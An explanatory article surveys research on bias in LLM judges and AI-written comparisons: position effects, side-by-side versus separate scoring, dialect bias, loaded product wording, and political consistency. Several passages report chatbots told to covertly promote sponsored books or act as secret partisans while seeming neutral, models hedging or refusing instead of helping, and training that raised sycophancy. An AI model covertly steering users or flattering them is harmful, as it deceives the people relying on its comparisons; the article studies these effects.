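Some evaluators treat a verdict that flips when the order changes as a tie. This records close calls accurately, but it can discard most of the evidence. In the news-summary test, swapping the order changed DeepSeek V4 Flash's verdict on 142 pairs, GPT-4o mini's on 329 and Claude Haiku 4.5's on 908. The data set seems to have held 1,000 pairs, in which case the rule would turn nine out of ten of Claude's verdicts into ties. By the formula, even an answer that deserved to win 95% of the time would be recorded as a tie about 85% of the time with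 Claude as the judge. The household might take such a tie to mean the two plans are equally good, when it only shows that the judge couldn't distinguish them.

A more efficient method estimates the judge's bias, b, and subtracts it. Pairs judged in both orders are the simplest data for this, but Cai and colleagues show that the bias can be recovered even if no pair appears twice. Suppose the judge sees Alder before Birch, Birch before Cedar, and Cedar before Alder. The three quality differences sum to zero, because each plan's quality is added once and subtracted once. The judge's three leanings, measured on the formula's scale before the sigmoid, therefore sum to exactly 3b.

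The method needs many judgements from the same model, because a single verdict doesn't show how strongly a judge leans. Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000. When nearly all the pairs were in one order, methods that ignored order got much worse at predicting human preferences, while the accuracy of those that estimated b held steady. A company testing its own assistant can collect enough judgements to do this, but a household with one question can't. The estimate also assumes that b stays the same from question to question, and a tester would have to redo it after an update like the one that reversed Gemini's preference.

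The most thorough correction is to build a model that can't use the order of the options. *Ranked by Position* reports how much this lowers ranking quality in a test on films. Ranking quality is a standard score that is higher when relevant items are near the top, with a maximum of 1.

| Reranker | Shift in output rank caused by position | Ranking quality | Irrelevant films lifted into the top five by reordering |
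|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.09 places | 0.829 | 12.0% |
| Reads the list in both directions | 0.71 places | 0.876 | 5.7% |
| Order-invariant | 0.06 places | 0.784 | 0% |
| Scores each film alone | 0 places | 0.763 | 0% |

Order-invariance reduced ranking quality by about 5%. The second row suggests that less bias doesn't always mean worse rankings, although that model also differed from the standard one in its training and design. A compromise is to penalise the standard model during training whenever two orders give different scores. That reduced the share of promoted films from 12% to 0.7%. Merely training it on shuffled lists had almost no effect. Only whoever builds the system can make any of these changes.

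### Maple in every order

All of these corrections reorder or rescore the options the model already has. If the chatbot again lists only Maple, Elm and Oak and leaves out the set-up fees, a model with no position bias will pick Maple in all six possible orders. The household might then trust the verdict because it stayed the same in a swap test, even though Cedar was never on the list.

The order of options can also cause some to be left out of a comparison. In the 88-page *CAVEAT* shop, the ranking determined which products the agents compared, and shuffling the few on the first page wouldn't have added the best one.

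## Judging options side by side or one at a time

A household that supplies all eight broadband plans and averages the verdicts over several orders avoids missing options and removes much of the position bias. But the model still compares each plan with its rivals, which may change which differences affect its verdict. Most research on this concerns LLM judges, because researchers can have them judge the same texts both side by side and one at a time.

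In pairwise judging, the model sees two items and names the better one. In pointwise judging, it scores each item without seeing the other, and the item with the higher score wins. An unbiased judge with a fine enough scale would pick the same item either way.

Pointwise and pairwise judging give different results partly because pointwise scores are rounded. Suppose a judge slightly favors confident wording, and its unrounded scores for two equally good answers would be 4.1 for the less confident one and 4.3 for the other on a five-point scale. Both answers get a 4 when scored separately, but when the judge has to name a winner, its preference for confident wording decides the result.

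Comparing options may also change what the judge pays attention to. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an interviewer choosing between Alice and Bob for an engineering job. If Alice speaks more fluently, the contrast may win her the job even if Bob has stronger technical skills. The paper cites psychological research from the 1970s in which people who compared options directly often relied on superficial features. If models do the same, comparing increases the bias, and a finer scale won't fix it.

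### Answers built to mislead

Researchers already knew that LLM judges tend to favour long answers and an authoritative tone. In June 2024, Jeong and colleagues argued that pairwise judging makes such biases worse. They used 319 pairs in which one answer followed the user's instruction and the other looked better but didn't. One instruction asked for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. The first answer listed uses in medicine, finance and elsewhere, while the second followed the instruction by describing one example, a robot vacuum cleaner. GPT-3.5 Turbo compared the two and chose the list for its breadth.

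The researchers also used 1,131 human verdicts on ordinary pairs of answers. The table shows how often each judge agreed with people.

| Judge | Misleading pairs, pointwise | Misleading pairs, pairwise | Ordinary pairs, pointwise | Ordinary pairs, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 36% | 52% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 68% | 62% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 55% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 52% | 69% |

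Pairwise judging did worse on the misleading pairs and better on the ordinary ones. Rounding can't explain the worse results on the misleading pairs, because the researchers calculated fractional scores for those pairs from the probability the model gave to each grade. Rounding may explain part of the advantage on the ordinary pairs, which used whole-number scores. On another set of 358 ordinary pairs with fractional scores, pairwise judging still did better, but its advantage with GPT-4o was 4 points instead of 17.

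The experiment inferred a preference for length or tone from wrong verdicts on pairs that other researchers had built to exploit such preferences, rather than measuring it directly. The loss of accuracy from judging side by side also fell from 16 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 2 for GPT-4o, so better judges may be less vulnerable.

Jeong and colleagues read the explanations behind 100 wrong pairwise verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described the flaw in the answer it then chose, but gave that flaw too little weight.

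### The same content in a more confident voice

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested superficial features more directly. They recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering. The rewrite was supposed to leave all facts and errors unchanged, and the judge then decided again.

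The four judges were open models from the Llama and Qwen families. The rewritten answer won about 35% of the time in pairwise judging, compared with 9% with pointwise scoring. All three kinds of rewriting worked about equally well. The judges saw each pair in both orders, so position bias is unlikely to explain the higher rate.

Another test used 400 requests with formatting rules that software can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. Judges were told to assess only whether the answers followed the rules. Both answers followed all of them, so the correct verdict was a tie, which judges could declare. When judges scored each answer separately, the scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases, but when they compared the answers side by side, they called a tie in only 2% to 7%. When one answer broke a rule and sounded assertive, side-by-side judges became much worse at picking the answer that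 followed the rules, while separate scores stayed about as accurate as before.

The high tie rates make pointwise scoring look slightly better than it is, because a seven-point scale also produces ties between answers that aren't equally good. Tripathi and colleagues left out GPT models, partly because those models have a strong position bias, so the 35% figure may not apply to GPT models.

A third option can also change how the other two rank against each other. Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama models rank three answers, then replaced one answer and asked again. In 7% to 17% of cases, the two remaining answers swapped places. If the same happens with products, replacing Oak in the broadband table could change whether Maple ranks above Elm, even though neither plan has changed.

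### Two dialects, one meaning

In the tests with ties, comparing options may only have revealed a preference that the scores were too coarse to show. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that comparison can strengthen a preference, because the models in that study gave scores from 1 to 5 both when they judged options side by side and when they judged them one at a time.

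The study used 2,019 pairs of tweets. Each pair expressed the same meaning in African American Vernacular English, a dialect historically associated with Black Americans, and in Standard American English. Three models rated every tweet on 12 traits, including intelligence, politeness and laziness, first alone and then next to its counterpart. The prompts in the main test didn't name the dialects.

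The study measures the gap with Cohen's d, which is the average difference between the paired scores divided by the standard deviation of those differences. If standard tweets scored 0.6 points higher on average and the differences had a standard deviation of 1 point, d would be 0.6. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

When the models rated tweets one at a time, all three found the standard versions more articulate, with effect sizes (d) between 0.59 and 0.69. Scores for determination barely differed between the versions. When the tweets were side by side, DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes grew by an average of 52% and passed 0.5 for every trait except determination. It gave the standard tweets an average of 3.3 for articulation and the others 1.8. The gaps also widened on most traits for GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Two other Llama versions showed no consistent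 widening, so the effect varies even within one family of models.

Two details of the method make the size of the increase uncertain. Llama 3.1 8B refused to rate about 40% of the tweets when they were shown alone but only 11% of the pairs, so its two sets of scores cover different tweets. The side-by-side prompt also called for scores for "Person 1" and "Person 2", whereas the other prompt covered only the content of a tweet. Some of the increase may therefore come from rating people instead of text.

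Kondapally and colleagues then tried to remove the bias by fine-tuning (further training) Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the standard version alone. When the model then rated tweets one at a time, the gap shrank for half of the traits, including laziness, incoherence and unsophistication. When it rated them side by side, the gaps on those three traits and five others grew, though mostly by smaller amounts. Auditors who test a model only on one item at a time could therefore approve a fix that makes comparisons worse.

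### When the model may decline to choose

*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) converted existing tests of social bias into isolated and comparative versions. In the isolated version, a model might have to say whether a school should hire Mary as a maths teacher. In the comparative version, it had to choose between Mary and James, though nothing in the question made either the better candidate.

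The study's bias score runs from −1 to 1. In a forced choice, it is the share of answers that favour one group minus the share that favour the other. On questions about who should get an opportunity, Llama 3.1 70B scored about 0.01 in the isolated version and 0.77 in the comparative one, where it chose the woman about 89% of the time. Qwen3 30B scored 0.04 on the same comparative questions.

Judging options one at a time looks fairer partly because the model doesn't have to choose between them. A model that approves both Mary and James gets a perfect score of 0, but a school with one vacancy still has to pick someone.

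Asking the models to reason step by step generally made the comparative bias worse. On one test of stereotypes, removing that instruction cut a DeepSeek model's bias score from 0.82 to 0.05. When the question contained enough information to settle the answer, the difference between judging options side by side and one at a time nearly disappeared.

The researchers also let the models reply "Prefer not to answer". They write that this rarely changed the bias score by more than 5 percentage points among the answers that still made a choice. Their results for gender don't fit that summary well. The score changed by at least 5 points in 23 of 50 combinations of model and test, and 15 of those came from two of the five tests. Llama 3.1 70B's score on the opportunity questions fell from 77 to 33 points, while some other scores rose.

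That measure also ignores how often a model declines. On BBQ, a test in which the correct response to an ambiguous story is to say that nobody can tell, the models declined at least 80% of the time. That left few biased answers, even if the answers they did give were heavily skewed. On StereoSet, where the model picks the odder of two sentences, they declined at most 20% of the time. Along with the rare ties that Tripathi and colleagues found, this suggests that models decline mainly when a question looks sensitive, which a close choice between two broadband plans probably doesn't.

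### Judges and their own answers

A judge may also favour its own answer over someone else's. This differs from favouring its own name or maker because it can happen when the answers carry no names. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had ten models judge pairs of answers and turned the verdicts into chess-style ratings. They compared each judge's rating of its own answers with the average rating from the other judges.

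On a standard set of difficult questions, the judges' scores for their own answers ranged from 38% below the other judges' average, for GPT-4o, to 90% above it, for GLM-4 Flash, a small Chinese model. On the team's own questions, the range was from 21% below to 56% above. So a judge can be biased for or against its own work. The other judges are an imperfect standard, since they may, for example, share a bias toward long answers.

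All of these judgements were pairwise, so the range doesn't show that comparing caused the bias. The same applies to *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which found that most pairwise judges favoured English answers over answers in other languages. Zhou, Luo and colleagues cite earlier studies that found a similar bias in pointwise scores, but they didn't measure which format made it stronger.

### What separate scores miss

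Pointwise scoring has a serious weakness too, because it can give the same score to answers that differ in quality. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of answers, both one answer at a time and side by side. The pointwise scale ran from 0 to 100, but GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores. As a result, 3,662 pairs tied even though the study's reference standard preferred one answer. When GPT-5 compared those pairs directly, it named a winner 97.9% of the time, with an accuracy of 78.5%. Guessing would have given about 50%, so many of the ties had hidden real differences.

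*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports contrary evidence. When GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini scored pairs of answers on a ten-point scale, the two scores differed by an average of 0.19 and 0.36 points, respectively, and neither model's scores reliably favoured one side. When asked to compare the answers, both models still picked winners, but on questions with nearly equal scores they often picked a different winner when asked again.

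The strength of the judge may explain part of this disagreement. Zhang and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o was more accurate with pairwise judging (90.5%) than with pointwise scores (88.0%), while smaller models did better with pointwise scores.

Repeating a comparison can show that a verdict is close to random, but it can't reveal a stable bias. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) tested models that judge recorded speech. One judge gave a louder version of a recording the same score as the original when scoring them separately, but preferred the louder version in 59% of direct comparisons. Judges also preferred speech with richer content in 57% to 85% of comparisons, although they didn't consistently rate it higher in separate scoring. Direct comparison brought out both preferences, though richer content is often a good reason to prefer an answer and loudness seldom is.

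### Assessing each item before comparing

Jeong and colleagues propose a hybrid method called PrePair. The judge first writes an assessment of each answer without seeing the other, then receives both answers with both assessments and picks a winner. In the example about artificial intelligence, GPT-3.5 Turbo now noted that the user had asked for one example and the first answer had given many, and it chose the answer about the vacuum cleaner.

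On the misleading pairs, the method raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 36% to 54% and GPT-4o mini's from 68% to 78%. GPT-4o gained only 0.3 points. On ordinary pairs, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini were each about 3 points less accurate than with plain pairwise judging, but still more accurate than with pointwise scores.

To check that the separation mattered, the researchers also had judges write the same kind of assessments with both answers in view. GPT-4o mini then reached only 69% on the misleading pairs. Writing the assessments separately made no difference for GPT-4o. The method therefore seems most useful for weaker judges, at least on this test.

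Assessing items one at a time takes one extra request per item, and each assessment can be reused in many comparisons. Eight assessments would cover all 28 pairs of the broadband plans.

A household can do something similar by opening a new chat for each plan and asking the same questions about two-year cost, speed, contract length and suitability for video. Elm should then get the same credit as Maple for handling several video streams. The household still needs the final comparison, because Maple and Cedar might both earn four stars out of five when the model scores them alone, which would hide that Cedar dominates Maple.

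### From judges to option tables

None of these studies had a model write a table of options for a person. Applying their results to such a table assumes that a model evaluates products in much the same way as it evaluates other models' answers. It also assumes that the resulting preference affects the table's wording, columns or final pick, even though a model writing a table, unlike one acting as a judge, doesn't have to pick a winner.

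Wang's experiment with software tools gives the first assumption some support. Empty praise in a listing drew models towards a tool that couldn't do the job. Wang didn't test whether the praise would have mattered less if the models had scored each tool alone.

The results probably apply best to close choices. In the study by Marcuzzi and colleagues, comparing options made little difference once the facts settled the answer, and the full figures settle the choice between Cedar and Maple. Alder and Birch are closer, since Birch costs €8 more over two years but is 50 Mbps faster, so a confident sentence copied from one provider's website could decide the model's pick. The risk is greater when comparing job applicants or universities, because these comparisons often depend on written descriptions and have no agreed formula for the best choice.

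The person reading the table also sees the options side by side. If the psychological research from the 1970s applies, a favorable adjective in one row could sway the reader even when the model evaluated every plan fairly.

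## How wording favours one option

A table can include every plan and every cost, in a fair order, and still favour one plan through the words in its cells. The model reads descriptions that companies and reviewers wrote, and loaded wording in them may change which option it prefers. It then writes its own descriptions, and their wording may change which option the user prefers.

### One cell written two ways

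Suppose the household's table has a column for reliability, and Cedar and Maple have the same record. An independent tester measured each plan once and got the advertised speed. Each company shut down its network for repairs twice last year, for a total of three hours.

| Version | Cedar | Maple |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Reached 250 Mbps in one independent test. The company shut down its network twice last year for repairs, for three hours in total. | Reached 200 Mbps in one independent test. The company shut down its network twice last year for repairs, for three hours in total. |
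| Tilted | Reached 250 Mbps in the only test so far, but Cedar cut customers off twice last year. | Two short interruptions occurred during repairs last year, but independent testing confirms a solid 200 Mbps. |

Nothing in the tilted row is false, but its wording favours Maple. Only Cedar's cell warns that the speed comes from a single test. The burden of proof also differs, because one test leaves Cedar's speed in doubt but "confirms" Maple's. Maple also gets the warm adjective "solid". *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes all of these devices in its list of 38 for political answers.

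The word "but" weakens whatever comes before it, so ending Cedar's cell on the outages and Maple's on the speed favours Maple. The wording also makes Cedar responsible for cutting customers off, whereas Maple's interruptions simply "occurred".

These devices create a slant only when they describe the same facts differently for each option. If testers had measured Maple's speed twenty times and Cedar's once, the warning would belong in Cedar's cell alone. A reader can notice the slant only by comparing the cells, because someone who asks about Cedar alone would see what looks like ordinary caution.

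### Loaded articles and product rankings

When someone asks a chatbot with web search for the best magnesium supplement, it often relies on comparison articles, whose writers know techniques for influencing human readers. *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* (Alhamoud, 2026) introduces FramingBench, which tests whether these techniques also influence models. The test applies 19 techniques from communication and advertising research to articles in 10 product areas without changing the product specifications.

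All seven models tested, including GPT-5.4 and a Claude Sonnet model, changed their product rankings, which a model relying only on the specifications would not have done. The most effective of the 19 techniques put a chosen product first in 76% of cases, compared with the 20% expected by chance among five equally good products. A typical loaded article probably has less influence, since the other techniques were less effective.

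Wang tested some common wording devices one at a time, adding each to the description of one of two software tools. A model that ignored the addition would pick that tool about half the time.

| Added to the description | Four models, average | o4-mini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superlatives | 85% | 99% | 48% |
| Promised results | 73% | 97% | 53% |
| Appeal to authority | 71% | 74% | 50% |
| Popularity with other users | 62% | 71% | 51% |
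| Neutral control | 52% | 49% | 51% |

Superlatives had the largest effect, although they give the least information. Claude hardly reacted to any single device, but marketing still affected it. In a separate experiment with four marketed versions of a description, it picked the marketed tool 29% to 69% of the time, depending on the version. Wang split these results by model after seeing the data, so the differences between models need to be replicated.

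Lior, Nacchace and Stanovsky (2025), in *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*, reworded 1,000 real sentences to sound more positive or more negative. The rewording affected eleven models' responses much as it affected people's, so a user can't count on a model to filter out a seller's favourable wording.

### Cleaning the text first

Developers defend models against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model inside a document. According to *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly*, these defences do little against loaded wording. That makes sense, because a flattering article contains no hidden command to detect.

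Cleaning the documents before the model ranked the products worked better, and so did having the user state the criteria. The household has stated its criteria by asking for speed, low cost and a short contract, which it can compare as numbers. If it asked for a "reliable" plan, adjectives would have more influence on the comparison.

A tool that removes persuasive wording has to distinguish it from information. *SCI-Defense* (2026) uses GPT-4o mini to score text added to a product description for five kinds of persuasion. The model is instructed to give a low score to one plainly stated safety certificate and a high score to a long string of endorsements. A tool like this should catch excessive praise, but it is likely to miss the bias in a dull description of a rival product or a caveat that appears in only one table cell.

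### Sponsored books

The best evidence on how a chatbot's wording influences people comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro. In two experiments in early 2026, 2,012 American e-book readers chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles, using either a search engine or a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The software randomly marked a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so a person who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

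| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

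Each participant was scored on the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. The detection score is the average across all participants.

The chatbot's wording affected these readers' choices far more than the order of the books did. The neutral chatbot and the one told to persuade used the same layout, with sponsored books first, so order can't explain the 34-point gap between them in how often readers chose those books. When the descriptions were neutral, putting sponsored books first raised that rate only about 7 points above chance.

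Earlier tests with AI shopping agents found large effects of order, but the tasks differed. The chatbot's searches returned five books at a time, few enough for a person to look at them all, and readers have their own tastes. Order probably matters more when people go through many pages of results.

The 34 points also overstate the effect of true statements, because the persuading chatbots made favourable claims that nobody could check against the catalogue 43 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for the others. Outright false claims were rare, with a gap of 3 points between sponsored and other books. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* cites an experiment by Tohidi and colleagues that better isolates the effect of accurate wording. In it, model-written articles that differed in emphasis but were equally accurate still shifted readers'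 attitudes to policies.

The slanted wording in the book experiments came from an instruction, as did the flattering descriptions of sponsored flights. The results show what a shop could achieve with a persuasive chatbot, but not how often chatbots slant their wording without being asked.

### Faint praise for the rivals

Salvi and colleagues had three models label the persuasive devices in each book description, and checked a sample of the labels against human ones. When told to persuade, the chatbots used superlatives or emotional language for sponsored books 96 percentage points more often than for other books. They added caveats to descriptions of the other books 55 points more often, and made those descriptions perfunctory 42 points more often. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average.

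How the chatbot treated the other books predicted people's choices best. Other things equal, people were 21 percentage points more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot put caveats on every rival and none on the sponsored books than when it spread caveats evenly. The difference was 19 points for flat descriptions of the rivals and 12 points for connecting a book to the reader's own tastes.

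Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots persuaded more by diminishing rivals than by praising sponsored books. The data support this only in part. Nearly every conversation contained extra praise for sponsored books, which left too little variation to measure its effect. The chatbots also chose their persuasion techniques in response to each reader, so interested and doubtful readers may have seen different wording. Randomly assigning the caveats about rival books would test the conclusion better.

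Only 22% of participants who used the persuading chatbot thought it was biased. When these participants named the promoted books, they were correct about 80% of the time.

Labels didn't help much. Even with labels and a warning before the task that the chatbot would promote some products, participants chose sponsored products 55.5% of the time. The data are compatible with anything from a 15-point fall to a 4-point rise, and Salvi and colleagues recruited the two groups weeks apart. The chatbots sometimes presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality. If a chatbot favours a sponsor by playing down the alternatives, there is also no particular passage to label, as *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* points out for influence through emphasis and omission.

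The harm in this experiment was probably small. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no reliable differences between groups. About 5 percentage points fewer kept it after learning about the persuasion. The catalogue came from lists of readers' favourite books, so one book picked at random may be almost as good as another. By contrast, steering a household from Cedar to Maple would cost it €168 over two years.

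### When nobody asks for a tilt

Models also change the tone of a text without being told to persuade anyone. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), GPT-3.5 Turbo and several Llama models changed the tone of about 15% of the news interviews and Amazon reviews they summarised. A smaller model, Phi-3 Mini, did so in 34.5%. For the reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral.

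A table built from such summaries would undersell some well-reviewed products, though this is bias only if it keeps happening to the same products. These models are all old now. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) found a similar tendency in news summaries, where several models use more framing than human writers do.

### Matching requests about opposite sides

Phan and colleagues, most of whom work at the Center for AI Safety, looked for uneven wording in language models' answers about politics. They made 50 pairs of topics, each with one topic associated with the American left and one with the right, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, or Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. They gave each model the same request about both topics in a pair, for example to argue that socialism is good and that capitalism is good. The requests used four verdicts (good, bad, right and wrong) and five phrasings,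 so each model answered 1,000 pairs of requests.

In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a ten-point critique of Christianity. Given the same request about Islam, it declined to attack the religion as a whole and instead criticised particular laws, governments and movements. Either answer could seem reasonable by itself.

An LLM judge, also GPT-5.5, gave two scores. For what the paper calls Sentiment Consistency, it read both answers together and decided whether their rhetoric differed not at all, slightly or frequently. For Helpfulness Consistency, it rated each answer separately as unhelpful, partly helpful or helpful. Higher is better for both.

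| Model, as of May 2026 | Similar rhetoric | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

A low rhetoric score doesn't show which side a model favours, because differences in either direction lower it. The score also depends heavily on how the request is phrased. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 71% when asked to "argue" a case and 18% when asked to "tell me how" good or bad something is.

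When Phan and colleagues repeated the scoring with three other judges, a model they had trained themselves still came first every time, but the rest of the ranking changed, though they report that the ranking stayed the same. Among the six commercial models in this check, GPT-5.5 had the best average of the two scores when it was the judge, and came fourth under each of the other judges.

### Why hedging everything passes only one score

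Suppose a model answers every political request by writing that supporters see benefits, critics see harms and the issue is complex. It would score very well on rhetoric because its answers about socialism and capitalism would match, but it would fail on helpfulness because it didn't give the argument the user asked for. Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024, came close to this, scoring 48.6% on rhetoric, above every model in the table, and only 24.4% on helpfulness.

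The second score therefore stops a model from looking fair by saying nothing. Despite its name, it measures equal treatment less well, because it only averages single answers. A model that helps one side fully and refuses the other gets 50%, the same as a model that half-helps both, so the rhetoric judge would have to detect the difference.

A model might also pass both scores by doing the opposite and arguing equally fiercely for whichever side the user requests. Phan and colleagues expect such a model to score low on rhetoric, since each of its answers is manipulative. But the judge's instructions define the lack of bias as symmetric treatment, and equally fierce arguments for both sides might meet that definition.

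None of the 1,000 pairs included a request for a balanced comparison. The helpfulness judge is instructed to treat splitting an answer into pros and cons as a failure. That is fair when the user wanted one side's case, but someone who asks for a neutral table wants that structure.

Phan and colleagues concluded that a system prompt doesn't remove the bias. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses on its website. The rhetoric score rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, while helpfulness fell from 64.3% to 52.4%, so the average hardly moved. But those instructions require Claude to end a persuasive piece with opposing views, and the helpfulness judge marks answers down for long passages of that kind. A user who wanted both sides could reasonably see the result as an improvement.

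### The comparison with a secret partisan

The paper's introduction makes the stronger claim that leading models often respond to charged questions "indistinguishably" from a model prompted to seem neutral while covertly pushing partisan beliefs. The paper doesn't report the test this claim would need, in which a judge reads ordinary answers mixed with covertly partisan ones and tries to tell them apart.

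The nearest evidence comes from a test of deliberate political bias rather than of wording in comparisons. Phan and colleagues told four models to act as a secret activist, first for the left and then for the right, without making false claims. A judge then rated how clearly each model's two answers on a topic differed. The difference was strong for 94% to 99% of topics with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3, but for only 12% with GPT-5.5.

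This shows that most of the models can tilt an answer either way on request while appearing neutral, but not that their everyday answers are equally tilted. GPT-5.5's similar answers might mean that it didn't follow the instruction, or that both answers had the same slant. The rhetoric scores are better evidence of uneven treatment, and they don't depend on the comparison with an activist.

### Training a model to treat both sides alike

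Phan and colleagues then tried to fix the problem in Qwen3-14B, a small open model, by training it on about 1,000 prompts. Half asked how good or bad something is, and a judge rewarded helpful answers. The other half were open requests to "tell me about" a topic. For these, the judge also saw one covertly left-wing and one covertly right-wing answer, and placed the model's answer on a five-point scale between them.

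The reward for an open request multiplies a number for balance by a number for substance:

| Answer | Balance | Substance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, with a real conclusion | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Somewhat slanted, with a real conclusion | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Balanced, with an empty conclusion | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly slanted, with a real conclusion | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Balanced, but only lists facts | 4 | 0 | 0 |

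The scores for balance and substance are multiplied, so a model that only lists facts about both sides scores zero, however balanced the list is.

Training raised the model's rhetoric score from 20.9% to 61.5%, higher than any other model's, and its helpfulness score from 51.6% to 95.1%. GPT-5.5 judged these results, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge during training, so the gains weren't limited to the judge used in training. Under DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strictest of the four judges, the model still scored 45.2% on rhetoric. Its score on Anthropic's own test with paired requests also rose, from 82% to 98%.

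Helpfulness may have improved partly because half the training prompts had the same form as one of the five phrasings in the test. Answers also earn marks for specific statistics and dates, but neither judge is told to check facts, so invented figures could earn marks too.

Training for consistency can have side effects. *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment* tested seven other methods on 108 models that researchers had deliberately given various faults. The methods generally reduced cheating on tasks but increased sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Phan and colleagues train their model differently, using outside judges, so it may not have become more sycophantic, but this would be worth checking.

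### When the two sides really differ

The main objection to this is that the paired topics may differ in fact, in which case their wording should differ too. Some of the 50 pairs are poor matches. One pairs systemic racism with rugged individualism, so the test included requests to argue that each is good. Hedging more about the first is hardly a sign of hidden political bias. Another pair is veganism and the carnivore diet. If medical research supports one diet better than the other, an honest answer should express more doubt about the weaker one.

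A judge may excuse a difference that the facts justify, because the device list includes false balance as a form of bias and the judge's instructions are to look for differences that reveal political bias. But the instructions include no method for deciding which differences the facts justify.

A model can be consistent in its standards and still reach different conclusions about two options. Phan and colleagues give the example of a person who says they hate cats. If this person dislikes all animals equally, the remark doesn't show a bias against cats. Similarly, a model could conclude that one diet has better evidence, as long as it applies the same standard of research quality to both and adds caveats in proportion to the gaps in the evidence.

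This is a better defence of the aim than of the score. The scores can still help to compare models, because every model was tested on the same pairs, but a perfect score might require false balance. The training has a similar weakness, because it rewards the midpoint between two partisan answers. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the midpoint on an issue isn't necessarily the consensus position. They write that their method doesn't change consensus positions, but neither score tests this.

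Koehler's carbon-tax question, on which nearly all the economists agreed, would make a good test. A model that applied the same standard to both camps would report each one's share in the same plain tone, and its answer would still heavily favour the majority.

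## What summaries of a debate leave out

Tests with paired requests show how a model argues for one side at a time. An objective summary of a debate has to fit both sides into one short text, so it compares viewpoints. The model chooses which sources to rely on, whose positions to include, how much space to give each position, and how to word it.

### Six speakers and four true sentences

Suppose the council of the invented broadband town debates whether to build a network of its own. Six councillors speak, in this order:

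| Speaker | Side | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| Abbott | For | A town network would lower bills |
| Brown | For | It would connect outlying farms, which no company plans to serve |
| Clarke | Against | The town would borrow €6 million, and if fewer than 40% of households signed up, the repayments would come out of the school budget |
| Dunn | Against | Only 25% signed up in a neighbouring town, which is still paying off its loan |
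| Evans | Against | Clarke is right about the loan, and the roadworks would hurt shops all summer |
| Fox | For | Faster connections would attract employers |

A resident asks a chatbot for an objective summary and gets four sentences. The council debated a town-owned broadband network. Abbott said it would lower bills, and Brown said it would connect farms that no company plans to serve. Evans warned that roadworks would hurt shops over the summer. Fox expected faster connections to attract employers.

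All four sentences are true, but the summary leaves out the loan, which all three opponents talked about. The only objection left is a summer of roadworks, which looks petty beside lower bills and new jobs.

If the summary added that Clarke and Dunn also opposed the plan, it would mention all six speakers but still leave out the loan, so counting names wouldn't reveal the omission. The resident would have to find each side's main argument in the debate and then check whether the summary includes it.

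### Leaving speakers out and misreporting them

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) measured such omissions in 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, with 1,242 speeches by 708 speakers. Five models summarised each debate. Another model then read only the summary and wrote out what the summary attributed to each speaker, and the researchers compared each reconstruction with the original speech.

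The measure matches words by meaning and has two parts, recall and precision. Recall is roughly the share of a speech's content that appears in the summary. Low recall indicates omission, or inclusion bias if it keeps happening to the same group. Precision is roughly how much of what the summary attributes to a speaker is supported by the speech, so low precision indicates misreporting.

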